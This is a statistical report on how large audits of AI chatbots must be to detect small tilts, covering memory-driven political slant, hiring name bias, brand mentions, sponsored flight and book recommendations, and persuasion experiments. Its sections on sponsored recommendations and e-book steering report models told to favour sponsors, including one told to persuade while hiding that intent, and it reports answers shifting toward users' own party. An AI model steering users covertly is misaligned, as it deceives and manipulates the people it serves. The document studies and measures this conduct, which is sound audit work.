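Tilts can also cancel across users. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports preliminary results from a Princeton audit of ChatGPT's memory, the feature that lets it use earlier conversations. In the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections, 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that sent political questions through their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated the slant of each answer from −3 (Democratic) to +3 (Republican) without knowing which answers had used memory.

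Sampling noise makes answers differ even if memory has no effect, and the repeated answers show by how much. The researchers therefore compare the gap between answers from different settings with the gap between two answers from the same setting.

Suppose the two answers without memory score 0 and −1, and the two with memory both score +1. The gaps within the two settings are 1 and 0, averaging 0.5. The four gaps between settings are 1, 2, 1 and 2, averaging 1.5. The estimated memory effect for this question is the difference between those averages, one point. If memory had no effect, the two kinds of gap would be equal on average.

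Across the audit, the gap between settings exceeded the gap within them by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale (p < 0.001). A p-value that low implies a standard error below 0.037, so an audit of this size could detect an excess of about 0.10 standard deviations.

An excess of 0.12 can come from shifts larger than 0.12 in individual answers, because the average gap grows slowly when answers already vary a lot at random. If repeated answers to a question vary by half the overall standard deviation, memory would have to shift every answer by nearly half the overall standard deviation, in one direction or the other, to produce that excess.

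Some of this movement was towards the user's own party. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations in that direction (p < 0.05), or about five percentage points on an evenly split choice. If the p-value was between 0.01 and 0.05, the smallest shift the audit could reliably detect was between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The estimate is below that, so it may well overstate the true shift. Detecting a shift half as large would take roughly 750 to 1,300 users.

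An audit that averaged over all users could miss this shift, because answers that move left for Democrats and right for Republicans cancel out. Reading the answers for obvious partisanship would hardly help either, because the judges found an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

### Value judgements in forced choices

*Utility Engineering* (2025) used forced choices to study the values of 23 models. Each question offered two of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and the model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question in both orders, usually ten times per order, and then fitted a utility, or degree of preference, to every outcome. In their statistical model, the probability that outcome *x* beats outcome *y* is

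$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. Two outcomes with equal average utility each win half the time.

Twenty answers are too few to detect a small preference between two particular outcomes. A test of one pair has 80% power only if the model prefers one outcome about 80% of the time. The fitted utilities are more precise because each outcome appears in many pairs. One experiment used 12,746 pairs drawn from 373 outcomes, an average of 68 pairs per outcome. With 20 answers per pair, the smallest detectable departure from a 50% win rate for a single outcome is 4 percentage points if the answers to each pair are independent and 17 points if they always agree. A model with firm preferences will be closer to 17.

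#### From a preference to an exchange rate

The most striking results in *Utility Engineering* are exchange rates. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to compare outcomes involving different numbers of lives in different countries, and fitted a curve in which utility grows with the logarithm of the number of lives. They report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

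A modest preference can produce a large exchange rate if the model's choices depend only weakly on the number of people saved. Suppose that saving ten times as many people raises an outcome's chance of being chosen only from 50% to 60%. A model that chooses one Japanese life over one American life 60% of the time then has an exchange rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life. With the same sensitivity to numbers, a model that chooses the Japanese life 52% of the time has a rate of about 1.6 to one. An error of a few points in the choice share can therefore change the exchange rate considerably, so an evaluator should report the shares and their uncertainty along with the rate.

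A model's forced choices also imperfectly predict its answers to open questions. In one test that used open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility in just over 60% of cases.

#### When the order decides the answer

*Utility Engineering* found that models often express indifference by choosing the same letter regardless of the order of the options. When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It always chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and always chose the car when it was $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns the constant "A" into an even split, and utilities fitted this way predicted the models' other choices better.

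More recent work still finds order effects larger than a small tilt, and their direction can change with the question:

- In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), the model under test favoured the second statement by 3.6 points in one political science replication and showed almost no order effect in another.
- *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* tested four open models. According to that paper (2026), swapping the options shifted their results by 4 to 8 points on average and by up to 25 points in a single condition.
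- *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found mostly small order effects, but GPT-5 mini favoured the last option by up to 23 points on yes-or-no questions and the first by 16 points when it restated its view freely.

An evaluator therefore can't measure the order effect once and subtract it everywhere. Asking every question in both orders removes it from the average, but a strong tendency to pick one letter can still hide a small preference. Suppose a model chooses the first option 95% of the time in either order. A preference that would move an evenly split model from 50% to 52% changes this model's average over both orders by only about 0.4 points. Detecting that change takes about 26,000 answers instead of 4,900.

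## What audits of product recommendations and hiring decisions were large enough to detect

Hiring audits avoid one difficulty of measuring political slant, which is agreeing on a reference point. Few people dispute that two applications that differ only in the applicant's name should have the same chance of success. Researchers have tested employers with such applications since at least 1970, and evaluators now test language models the same way.

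### Matched applications sent to employers

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers. They randomly gave half the résumés names common among white Americans, such as Emily Walsh, and the other half names common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 9.65% of the first group and 6.45% of the second. If the callbacks were independent, the standard error of this 3.2-percentage-point gap was 0.8 points, so the study could reliably detect a gap of about 2.2 points.

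The study was too small to reliably detect a gap of the overall size in some subgroups. The gap for men was 3.0 points, almost the same as the overall gap, but with only 1,124 résumés it narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). For women applying for sales jobs, the gap was 1.5 points (p = 0.35). The smallest detectable gap in that subgroup was 4.6 points, so the result is weak evidence that employers treated these women equally.

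Detecting a difference between two gaps takes about four times as many résumés as detecting a single gap of the same size. Each gap is estimated from half of the résumés, which doubles its variance, and subtracting one from the other doubles the variance again. "Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?" concludes that the racial gap in callbacks widens with résumé quality, because better résumés raised callbacks by 2.3 points for white names and 0.5 points for Black names. But the 1.8-point difference between those effects is only about 1.1 standard errors.

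Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent 83,643 applications to 108 large companies. Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with distinctively white names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names. The estimated gap of 2.1 percentage points had a standard error of 0.17.

With the same design, about 4,500 applications would have given 80% power to detect that gap. The researchers sent 80,000 because they wanted to know which companies discriminate, and so planned about 1,000 applications per company. Even with that many, the smallest detectable gap at a single company is about 4.3 points. They identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants, with a false discovery rate of at most 5%.

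The experiment also shows how much pairing can help. Half of the applications had Black names and half had female names, but the standard error was 0.17 points for the racial gap and 0.30 points for the gap between sexes. Each job received applications in pairs, with one white and one Black name, so differences between jobs largely cancelled out of the estimated racial gap. The researchers didn't balance sex within jobs, and a job could receive from zero to eight applications with female names. The variance of the estimate for sex was about three times as large, so pairing improved precision roughly as much as tripling the number of applications would have.

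The average gap between men and women was close to zero because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across companies.

### The same test on language models

An evaluator can randomly assign names to job applications sent to a model, as researchers do with employers, and the comparison can be cleaner. An employer who received the same résumé twice under different names would become suspicious, so researchers have to vary the rest of the résumé too. A model that starts each request afresh has no memory of the first version, so the evaluator can change only the name and repeat the test as often as the budget allows.

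Repetition can't make up for having too few names. A name can also suggest social class or age, so a gap between two names may have little to do with race. Kline and colleagues used about 500 full names for each combination of race and sex, so it's unlikely that a few unusual names caused their result.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted this experiment to 14 models. They created four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real job postings, or 24,024 pairs in total. The applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in their names, one distinctively white and the other distinctively Black. The researchers showed each model one applicant at a time and asked for a "yes" or "no" on whether that person should advance to a phone interview.

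The table shows six of the models. A positive gap favours white names. The last column is calculated from the published intervals.

| Model | "Yes" answers | Gap in points | 95% interval | Pairs with different answers | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.82 to +2.43 | 5.8% | 0.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | −3.01 | −3.50 to −2.51 | 15.2% | 0.7 points |
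| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −1.91 to −1.29 | 5.9% | 0.4 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | −0.67 | −0.87 to −0.47 | 2.3% | 0.3 points |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 | −0.61 to +0.27 | 11.7% | 0.6 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 | −0.48 to +0.21 | 7.4% | 0.5 points |

This audit was easily large enough to detect a two-point tilt. Pairing helped because the two answers rarely differed. For Gemma, they differed in 2.3% of pairs, and the same precision without pairing would have taken about 20 times as many applications. Across the 14 models, detecting a two-point gap takes about 450 to 3,000 pairs, depending on how often the two answers differ.

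GPT-5.4-mini showed no detectable gap, and its interval excludes a gap of even half a point in either direction. Names can still affect individual decisions when the average gap is small. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers to about one pair in nine (2,803 pairs), favouring the white name in 1,382 and the Black name in 1,421. To find out whether race is responsible, an evaluator could compare pairs of names from the same group. If the answers differ just as often, the model is probably reacting to any change of name.

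The precision applies only to the conditions Gao and colleagues tested. They set the temperature to zero, which reduces the number of pairs that split by chance, and they switched off reasoning in the GPT-5 models. An employer using other settings could get a different gap.

The study's broader conclusion is that the direction of hiring bias reversed between generations of models. Nine of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favoured Black names, or seven after a Bonferroni correction, and none significantly favoured white names. But the study includes only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo. Its result is very precise, but adding more applications can't show whether other models of its time behaved the same way.

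Gao and colleagues also state that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap exceeds the 1.6-point gap they give for human employers. Kline and colleagues' main estimate for employers is 2.1 points, which is about equal to the model's gap. In log-odds, however, the model's gap is more than twice as large, because its output was "yes" for 91% of applicants, while employers contacted only 24%.

### When two large audits disagree

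Gao and colleagues also tested the effect of sex, using 48,048 pairs per model. GPT-4o-mini favoured women by 1.85 points (interval 1.65 to 2.04). *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that Rozado separately tested 22 models across 70 professions and found that nearly all the models preferred female candidates.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a gap in the other direction. They created 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and planned nearly 1.5 million requests to five models, including GPT-4o-mini. In one task, the models estimated a salary, and every model's average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. For GPT-4o-mini, the difference was $899.

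Both studies are large enough that chance probably doesn't explain their disagreement. They measured different decisions, and Keita and colleagues changed the applicant's description as well as the name, using words such as "technical" in the male versions and "understanding" in the female versions. The gap they found therefore combines the effects of the applicant's apparent sex and these descriptions.

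To separate the two, they ran a check with 300 résumés and four models. A male name, title and pronouns measurably raised the salary estimates of three models when they acted as an ordinary recruiter, but of only one when it acted as a senior expert. Where they detected this effect, it made up roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. Detecting an effect one third the size takes nine times as many résumés, other things being equal, and this check used only about an eighth as many. The null results for the senior expert are therefore weak evidence that the name had no effect.

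*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) compares ways of asking a model about the same applicants. Its hiring audit could detect a gap of 0.47 percentage points in yes-or-no decisions, 0.06 points in ratings or 0.25 places in rankings. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that none of the 36 planned comparisons, which also covered lending and medical triage, remained significant after correction. Switching between rating and ranking mattered about as much as the applicant's group. An evaluator should therefore use the employer's format, because a larger sample in another format would only measure a different effect more precisely.

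### Position bias and how to order the options

An audit that shows a model several applicants or products at once must also account for position bias, the effect of answer order described earlier. An evaluator can test both orders of two options, but ten products can be listed in 3.6 million orders, so the evaluator has to choose which ones to test.

One solution is a Latin square, a set of orders in which each product occupies each place exactly once, so ten products need only ten orders. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* used Latin squares and found that being listed first raised an item by 0.11 places in one kind of ranking, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.18. If one group's applicants had always come first, this advantage would have looked like a small preference for that group.

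Randomly shuffling the list for every prompt also removes position bias on average, but the effect of position remains as noise. In the earlier example of a model that picks the first option 95% of the time, detecting a weak preference takes about 26,000 answers if the evaluator analyses the two orders separately and averages the results. If the evaluator shuffles the order and then ignores it in the analysis, the number rises to about 135,000. The evaluator should therefore record the order of every list, even when it is random.

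Audits that show the model one applicant at a time, as Gao and colleagues did, have no presentation order to balance. The same is true when a user asks for a recommendation without listing any products.

### How often to repeat a brand question

Companies that want to know how often chatbots mention their brand usually ask the same question several times. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) examines how many repetitions this takes by reanalysing five earlier studies with about 190,000 observations in total. The listed studies total only about 15,900 answers, so an observation is presumably something smaller than an answer, such as whether one brand appears in it.

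Żatuchin simulated the simplest kind of audit, in which one model answers two versions of a prompt, such as requests for a gift for a husband and for a wife. The outcome is the number of brands in each answer. Cliff's δ measures the difference as the probability that a random answer to the first version names more brands than a random answer to the second, minus the probability that it names fewer.

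| Difference | Cliff's δ | Power with 5 answers per version | Answers per version for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.147 | 0.01 to 0.05 | more than 40 |
| Medium | 0.33 | 0.05 to 0.10 | 30 or more |
| Large | 0.474 | 0.15 to 0.19 | 15 to 25 |

Several published brand audits used five answers per prompt, and an audit of that size would usually miss even a large difference. When each answer either names a brand or doesn't, Cliff's δ is the difference between the two shares of answers that name it. A "large" difference is then 47 percentage points and a "small" one is 15. A two-point tilt has a δ of 0.02, far below any value in the table.

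#### Why one answer can sometimes be enough

Żatuchin also finds that one or two answers per question are enough in a study of 250 different questions. The aim of such a study is to tell the questions apart, whereas the table covers detecting a difference between two versions of one question. Some questions produce long lists of brands and others produce almost none. Differences between combinations of question and model accounted for 84% of the variance in brand counts (on a logarithmic scale), and variation between repeated answers accounted for the other 16%. A single answer therefore usually indicates whether a question produces many brands or few.

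Gemini's answers to five versions of one gift question were much more alike, with differences between the versions accounting for only about 7% of the variance. Reliably telling the versions apart would take an estimated 56 answers to each, but the data were too limited to rule out a number as low as 19 or to set any upper limit.

Żatuchin therefore recommends a pilot with about ten answers per prompt. The number of answers needed per prompt is four times the variance between repeated answers, divided by the variance between the prompts being compared. With that many answers, 80% of the variance in the prompts' averages reflects real differences. The rule doesn't give the number needed to detect a tilt. With one answer to each of 250 unrelated questions, the smallest detectable tilt from an even split is still about nine percentage points.

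#### Corrections and commercial interest

These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. In the first version, some results came from synthetic data that had replaced the real data, and others from counting the word "Research" instead of brands. Żatuchin has withdrawn the fixed recommendations of 5 to 20 answers per prompt that were based on those results.

Żatuchin conducted all five studies and is also chief executive of Rankfor.AI, which sells brand-monitoring tools that use this method. Żatuchin found some independent support in three datasets that other researchers had collected, where 37 of the method's 39 predictions were accurate, but none of these datasets is about brands. In one of them, a political questionnaire that ChatGPT answered 100 times, the median power to detect large differences was 0.43 with five answers and reached 0.80 with ten. Both versions of the paper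 support the conclusion that five answers are too few, but the exact numbers will vary between audits.

### Sponsored recommendations

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, tested how models respond when a company asks them to favour its sponsors. They told each of 12 models that it was an assistant on a travel site that had agreements with certain airlines. A user then asked for help choosing between a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 and a comparable unsponsored one for $500 to $700. Each model made the choice 100 times.

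The ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. With 100 trials, a result near 50% has a 95% interval about 20 points wide. The smallest detectable difference between two such models is also about 20 points, and detecting a two-point difference would take about 9,800 trials per model. Six of the 12 models scored between 44% and 50%, so the test cannot reliably rank those six.

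A hundred trials are more than enough to detect a very large effect. When the user asked for a neutral comparison table first and then the cheapest acceptable flight, the open models' average rate of recommending the sponsored flight fell from 47% to 1%. Neither of the two OpenAI models recommended the sponsored flight in its 100 trials, but by the rule of three, each model's true rate could still be as high as 3%.

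The same study's conclusion about commissions is stronger than its sample supports. The researchers varied the site's commission from 1% to 20% and the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000, and ran 100 trials of GPT-3.5-turbo for each combination. Greater wealth raised the rate of sponsored recommendations by 78 to 80 percentage points. The researchers describe the model as essentially indifferent to the commission. Averaged over the four levels of wealth, the rate was one point lower at a 20% commission than at 1%, but the 95% interval runs from about six points lower to four points higher. The commission clearly matters much less than wealth, but the experiment could easily have missed an effect of three or four points.

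The choice of AI judge had a larger effect than sampling error. With GPT-4o as the judge, the average for the open models was 47%, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. On the same replies, GPT-oss-120b gave 65% and GPT-4o-mini gave 71%. In an early run, GPT-oss-120b used up its 64-token limit on reasoning before it could give a verdict, and the sponsored rate appeared to be 4.7%. An evaluator could avoid much of this uncertainty by requiring the model to end its answer with the chosen flight number, which a simple program can read.

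These results show what the models recommend. How many travellers would buy the more expensive flight is a question for experiments with users.

### A brand that appears in 5% of answers

Most brands appear in only a small share of answers. Suppose a model names a brand in 5% of its answers and a new version names it in 7%. This two-point rise is easier to detect than a rise from 50% to 52%, because yes-or-no outcomes vary less when one of them is rare:

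$$n = 2.80^2 \times \frac{0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.07 \times 0.93}{0.02^2} \approx 2{,}200$$

The evaluator needs about 2,200 independent answers from each version, instead of 9,800. The old version's answers would mention the brand about 110 times and the new version's about 155 times. With 100 answers from each, the expected counts are five and seven, and the test has less than a 10% chance of detecting the rise.

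The calculation assumes a single brand, chosen in advance. An evaluator who tracks 50 brands and uses a Bonferroni correction needs about 4,800 answers from each version.

A rise from 5% to 7% is also a large change for the brand, which now appears 40% more often. The same change in log-odds would move an evenly split choice to about 59%, which would take only about 490 answers from each version to detect. An evaluator who suspects that a company is weakly promoting a minor brand therefore needs fewer answers when asking the model to choose between that brand and a close rival.

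Counting errors are especially harmful when a brand is rare. In one of Żatuchin's studies, the original software counted brand names that appeared inside other words, so it found the accounting firm EY in 2,912 of 3,750 answers, while a corrected search found it in 437. Suppose a similar fault adds a false mention to 10% of the answers that don't name the brand. Shares of 5% and 7% then appear as 14.5% and 16.3%, which shrinks the difference to 1.8 points. The false mentions also add noise, and the evaluator needs about 6,300 answers from each version, nearly three times as many as without the fault. Reading a few dozen of the supposed mentions would probably reveal the problem with much less work than collecting the extra answers.

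## Experiments that measure the effect on users

If a chatbot recommends a sponsored flight in 47% of its answers, some users will ignore the advice and others would have bought the flight anyway, so the 47% doesn't measure how many choices the advice changes. To measure that, an evaluator has to observe people, preferably in a randomised experiment.

The usual experiment is an A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns each user to one of two versions of a product and compares what the two groups then do. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, so if their behavior differs by more than chance would explain, the difference between versions caused it.

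An experiment on users measures what they choose or believe, not what the model writes. A tilt in the model's answers may have no effect on users' choices, which may also change for other reasons, such as the new version being faster.

### Steering shoppers towards sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured steering without needing an unsteered group. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495, and the readers expected to receive the book they chose. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Software randomly selected a fifth of the books each person saw and marked them as sponsored.

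Because books are marked as sponsored at random, sponsored books are on average no better or worse than the rest. People who aren't steered will therefore pick one 20% of the time, whatever their tastes, and this is the neutral rate. In a real shop, publishers might pay to promote their best books, so a high share of sponsored sales could reflect quality rather than steering.

Knowing the neutral rate also reduces the number of participants needed. Detecting a rise from 20% to 22% takes about 3,200 people when the 20% rate is already known, and about 13,000 in total when a second group is needed to estimate it.

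| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

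Each group had about 400 people, enough to detect a difference of roughly 10 percentage points. The persuasive chatbot's effect was four times that size, so there is little doubt that it is real. Even when instructed to hide its intent, the chatbot doubled the rate seen in the neutral condition.

The smaller differences are less certain. The search page's 22.4% is not significantly above 20%, but a group of that size can reliably detect only a rise of 5.6 points or more. With labels and a warning, the rate was 5.7 points lower, at 55.5%. That difference was not significant either, and its 95% interval runs from a 12.5-point fall to a 1.1-point rise. The labels and warning didn't stop the steering, since 55.5% is still far above 20%, but they may have reduced it somewhat.

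The groups that saw labels or talked to the concealing chatbot took part in February, after the other three had finished in January, so comparisons between the January and February groups are not strictly randomised. Comparing each group with 20% avoids this problem, because the software marked books at random within every session.

#### Why suspicion is a poor detector

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

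In the group whose chatbot concealed its persuasion, 14.6% reported bias. The published accuracy figures imply that about 12% reported it in the search group, where any effect on choices was small. Concealed persuasion therefore raised reports of bias by about three points, but sponsored choices by 18 points. An evaluator could detect the steering from the choices of about 100 people per group, but would need a few thousand per group to detect it from their reports of bias.

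Search users who became suspicious were also about as accurate as if they had guessed, since only 24% of the books they named were sponsored. Among suspicious users of the concealing chatbot, 68% of the books named were sponsored, so the few people who noticed something were often right about which books it was pushing. But each person used only one version of the shop and could not compare its recommendations with an impartial chatbot's. A company that waits for complaints will mostly hear about steering much cruder than a small tilt.

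#### Whether people wanted what they chose

Salvi and colleagues then offered participants a dollar in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. The researchers take this as a sign that the persuaded participants valued their choices, but this is weak evidence because the smallest detectable difference between two groups was about nine percentage points.

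When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points in all three persuasion groups and by 3.2 points in the group whose chatbot only placed sponsored books first. All four drops were significant (p < 0.001). The same 400 people per group were enough to detect these much smaller changes because the researchers could compare each person's second answer with the first.

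### Adjusting for what people thought before

Opinion experiments gain even more from earlier answers. Suppose an evaluator wants to detect a two-point shift on a scale from 0 to 100, and opinions have a standard deviation of 27 points. That figure is an assumption, and it varies with the question. By the basic formula for two separate groups,

$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.80^2 \times 27^2}{2^2} \approx 2{,}860 \text{ people per group}$$

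Most of those 27 points come from differences that existed before anyone used the chatbot. The evaluator can ask for each person's opinion beforehand, use it to predict their later answer, and compare the groups on the gap between the actual and predicted answers. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of ρ, the variance of that gap is 1 − ρ² of the original variance. With a correlation of 0.8, that is 36%, and the evaluator needs about 1,030 people per group.

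The 0.8 is also an assumption, but a realistic one. *Sharp Bounds on the Variance of General Regression Adjustment in Randomized Experiments* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.83 between earlier and later ratings in an experiment on whether the sitcom *Little Mosque on the Prairie* reduces prejudice.

Subtracting the first answer from the second works nearly as well at this correlation and takes about 1,140 people per group. At a correlation of 0.5, subtraction doesn't reduce the variance, because the noise in the first answer offsets the benefit, while the prediction method still removes a quarter of the variance. For both methods, people have to give the first answer before they use the product. Otherwise it would already contain part of the effect, and the adjustment would remove that part.

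### How far a persuasive chatbot moves opinion

Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to talk with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants rated their preference between the two candidates on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Afterwards, the two groups differed by 2.9 points, with a standard error of 0.44.

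This is the gap between two chatbots that argue in opposite directions. If both were equally persuasive, each moved opinion by about 1.4 points. Using opposing chatbots instead of one chatbot and a control group doubles the expected gap, so the experiment needs a quarter as many people.

The earlier answers, together with the experimental conditions, explained 94% of the variance in the later answers, because few people change their minds about a presidential candidate. Without the earlier answers, the standard error would have been about 1.8 points, and a 2.9-point gap would not have been significant. The study would have needed about 16 times as many people to reach the same precision.

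*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that chatbots that focused on policy moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris and likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025, Lin and colleagues found gaps of about 10 points between opposing chatbots. When they told the chatbots not to use facts and evidence, the gap shrank by 5.9 points in Canada and 7.7 in Poland.

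An evaluator who checks answers for false statements could therefore miss much of what persuades people. David Rand, a senior author on both experiments, told Waldron that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission."

The second experiment is much larger. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a given position. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The average effect was 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. They estimate that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would raise it to 15.9.

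The researchers also compared two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The March 2025 version moved opinion 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, so an update can change how persuasive a model is without changing its name. This difference doesn't show a tilt, because the researchers chose which side each model argued for.

The smallest precisely measured effect in this experiment came from giving the models information about the user, such as the person's initial opinion. This added 0.43 points, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64. The width of that interval implies that even this experiment had a minimum detectable effect of about 0.3 points.

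Both experiments probably overstate what an ordinary chatbot does to its users' opinions. The researchers instructed the models to persuade, and the British conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, point out that outside an experiment people meet many competing messages and can ignore any of them. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that the American participants also knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. It is unclear whether people who don't know this would be easier or harder to persuade.

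### Why a small tilt barely moves the average user

A small tilt makes one-sided conversations slightly more common, so most users get the same kind of conversation as before. Suppose a one-sided conversation moves opinion by four points, which lies between the American and British results, and an update replaces two balanced conversations in every 100 with one-sided ones. The average opinion then moves by 0.02 × 4 = 0.08 points.

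With a standard deviation of 27, detecting a shift of 0.08 points takes about 1.8 million people per group. Adjusting for each person's earlier answer reduces this to about 640,000 if the earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8. An evaluator who reads the conversations needs at most 9,800 from each version to detect the same two-point rise.

The unadjusted experiment needs about 180 times as many people as the output test needs answers. This is because a reader can tell directly whether an answer is one-sided, but a one-sided answer moves a user's opinion by only four points, on a scale where people differ by 27 points for unrelated reasons.

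The number of people needed depends heavily on the assumptions. If the extra conversations replace ones that favoured the other side, each changes opinion by eight points instead of four, and 450,000 people per group are enough without adjustment. A lasting effect is much harder to detect. In the British experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If 40% of the 0.08 points remains, detecting it takes about 11 million people per group.

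Purchases are easier to influence than political opinions. In the book experiment, the concealing chatbot raised the share of sponsored choices by about 21 points above the neutral rate. If an update makes a model steer two more conversations in every 100 in this way, the share of sponsored purchases rises from 20% to 20.4%. Detecting that increase takes about 150,000 shoppers per group.

### What large platforms can measure

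Advertisers have long had to look for small effects in very noisy data. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 online advertising experiments with large American retailers and financial firms. Most of the campaigns reached hundreds of thousands of people or more.

In their typical example, a campaign that costs 14 cents per person has to raise sales by 35 cents per person to earn a 25% return. Sales average $7 per person, with a standard deviation of $75, because most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot. With a one-sided test, an experiment with 200,000 users would detect this effect about 26% of the time, and one with two million users would detect it about 95% of the time.

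The 35-cent effect of a successful advertising campaign is 0.5% of a standard deviation. The 0.08-point shift in opinion is only 0.3% of a standard deviation, so it is harder to detect.

Finding out whether a campaign was profitable takes even more data. The median 95% interval for the return on investment was about 100 percentage points wide. The median campaign would have had to be nine times larger to distinguish a 50% return from breaking even.

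Comparing people who happened to see an advertisement with people who didn't cannot replace a randomised experiment. Lewis and Rao give the example of an advertisement that breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000. If viewers were already ten percentage points more likely to buy than non-viewers, that difference would be 600 times the effect. An auditor who compares the opinions of people who prefer different chatbots faces the same problem, since people with different politics may choose different products.

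Platforms can make their experiments more precise with CUPED, short for "controlled experiments utilizing pre-experiment data". It is the same adjustment as before, with users' past behaviour in place of an earlier survey answer. *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data*, by Deng, Xu and colleagues, reports that CUPED cut the variance by about half on Microsoft's search engine Bing, so an experiment needed about half as many users. Halving the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7 between past and present behaviour. Large experimentation platforms have since adopted and extended the method, according to Deng, Xifara and colleagues (2023).

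A chatbot company with an audience as large as OpenAI's could measure very small effects on purchases. In the opening example, 12 million people each ask one relevant question a week. If the company split them evenly between two versions of the chatbot and could see what they bought, it could detect a change of about 0.07 percentage points in a purchase rate near 20% within a week, even without CUPED. That change corresponds to about three more steered conversations in every 1,000, if each steered conversation has the effect that the concealing chatbot had.

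Such a company could also introduce a tilt unintentionally. If it tests many versions and keeps the one that brings in the most revenue, that version may favour sponsors. The company's data would show the rise in sponsored sales, but it would have to examine the answers to learn why sales rose.

Opinions are harder for a company to measure than purchases because it has to ask users for them. Even if the company compares each person's answer with an earlier one, detecting the 0.08-point shift would require about 1.3 million people to complete both surveys. A company that checks the results as they arrive also needs one of the stopping rules described earlier.

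### What outside auditors can do instead

Outside auditors can't assign a company's users to different versions, and they rarely see what users buy. They can recruit their own participants, but far too few to detect a small tilt. With 2,000 people whose opinions were also measured beforehand, the smallest detectable shift in average opinion is about two points. If a one-sided conversation moves opinion by four points, half of all conversations would have to change from balanced to one-sided to produce that shift.

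Detecting the 0.08-point shift would take 1.3 million participants. At the $2 that Salvi and colleagues paid each participant, that would cost about $2.6 million, before any recruitment fees.

Auditors therefore gain far more by testing outputs. In the book experiment, steering was visible in the text even when users missed it. When the chatbot concealed its intent, its descriptions of sponsored books were on average 29 words longer than those of other books, and it tied sponsored books to the reader's tastes 33 percentage points more often. If the 33-point difference varies between conversations with a standard deviation of 50 points, an auditor who knows which books are sponsored could detect it in about 20 conversations. Without that knowledge, an auditor has to test many candidates and correct for the number of tests.

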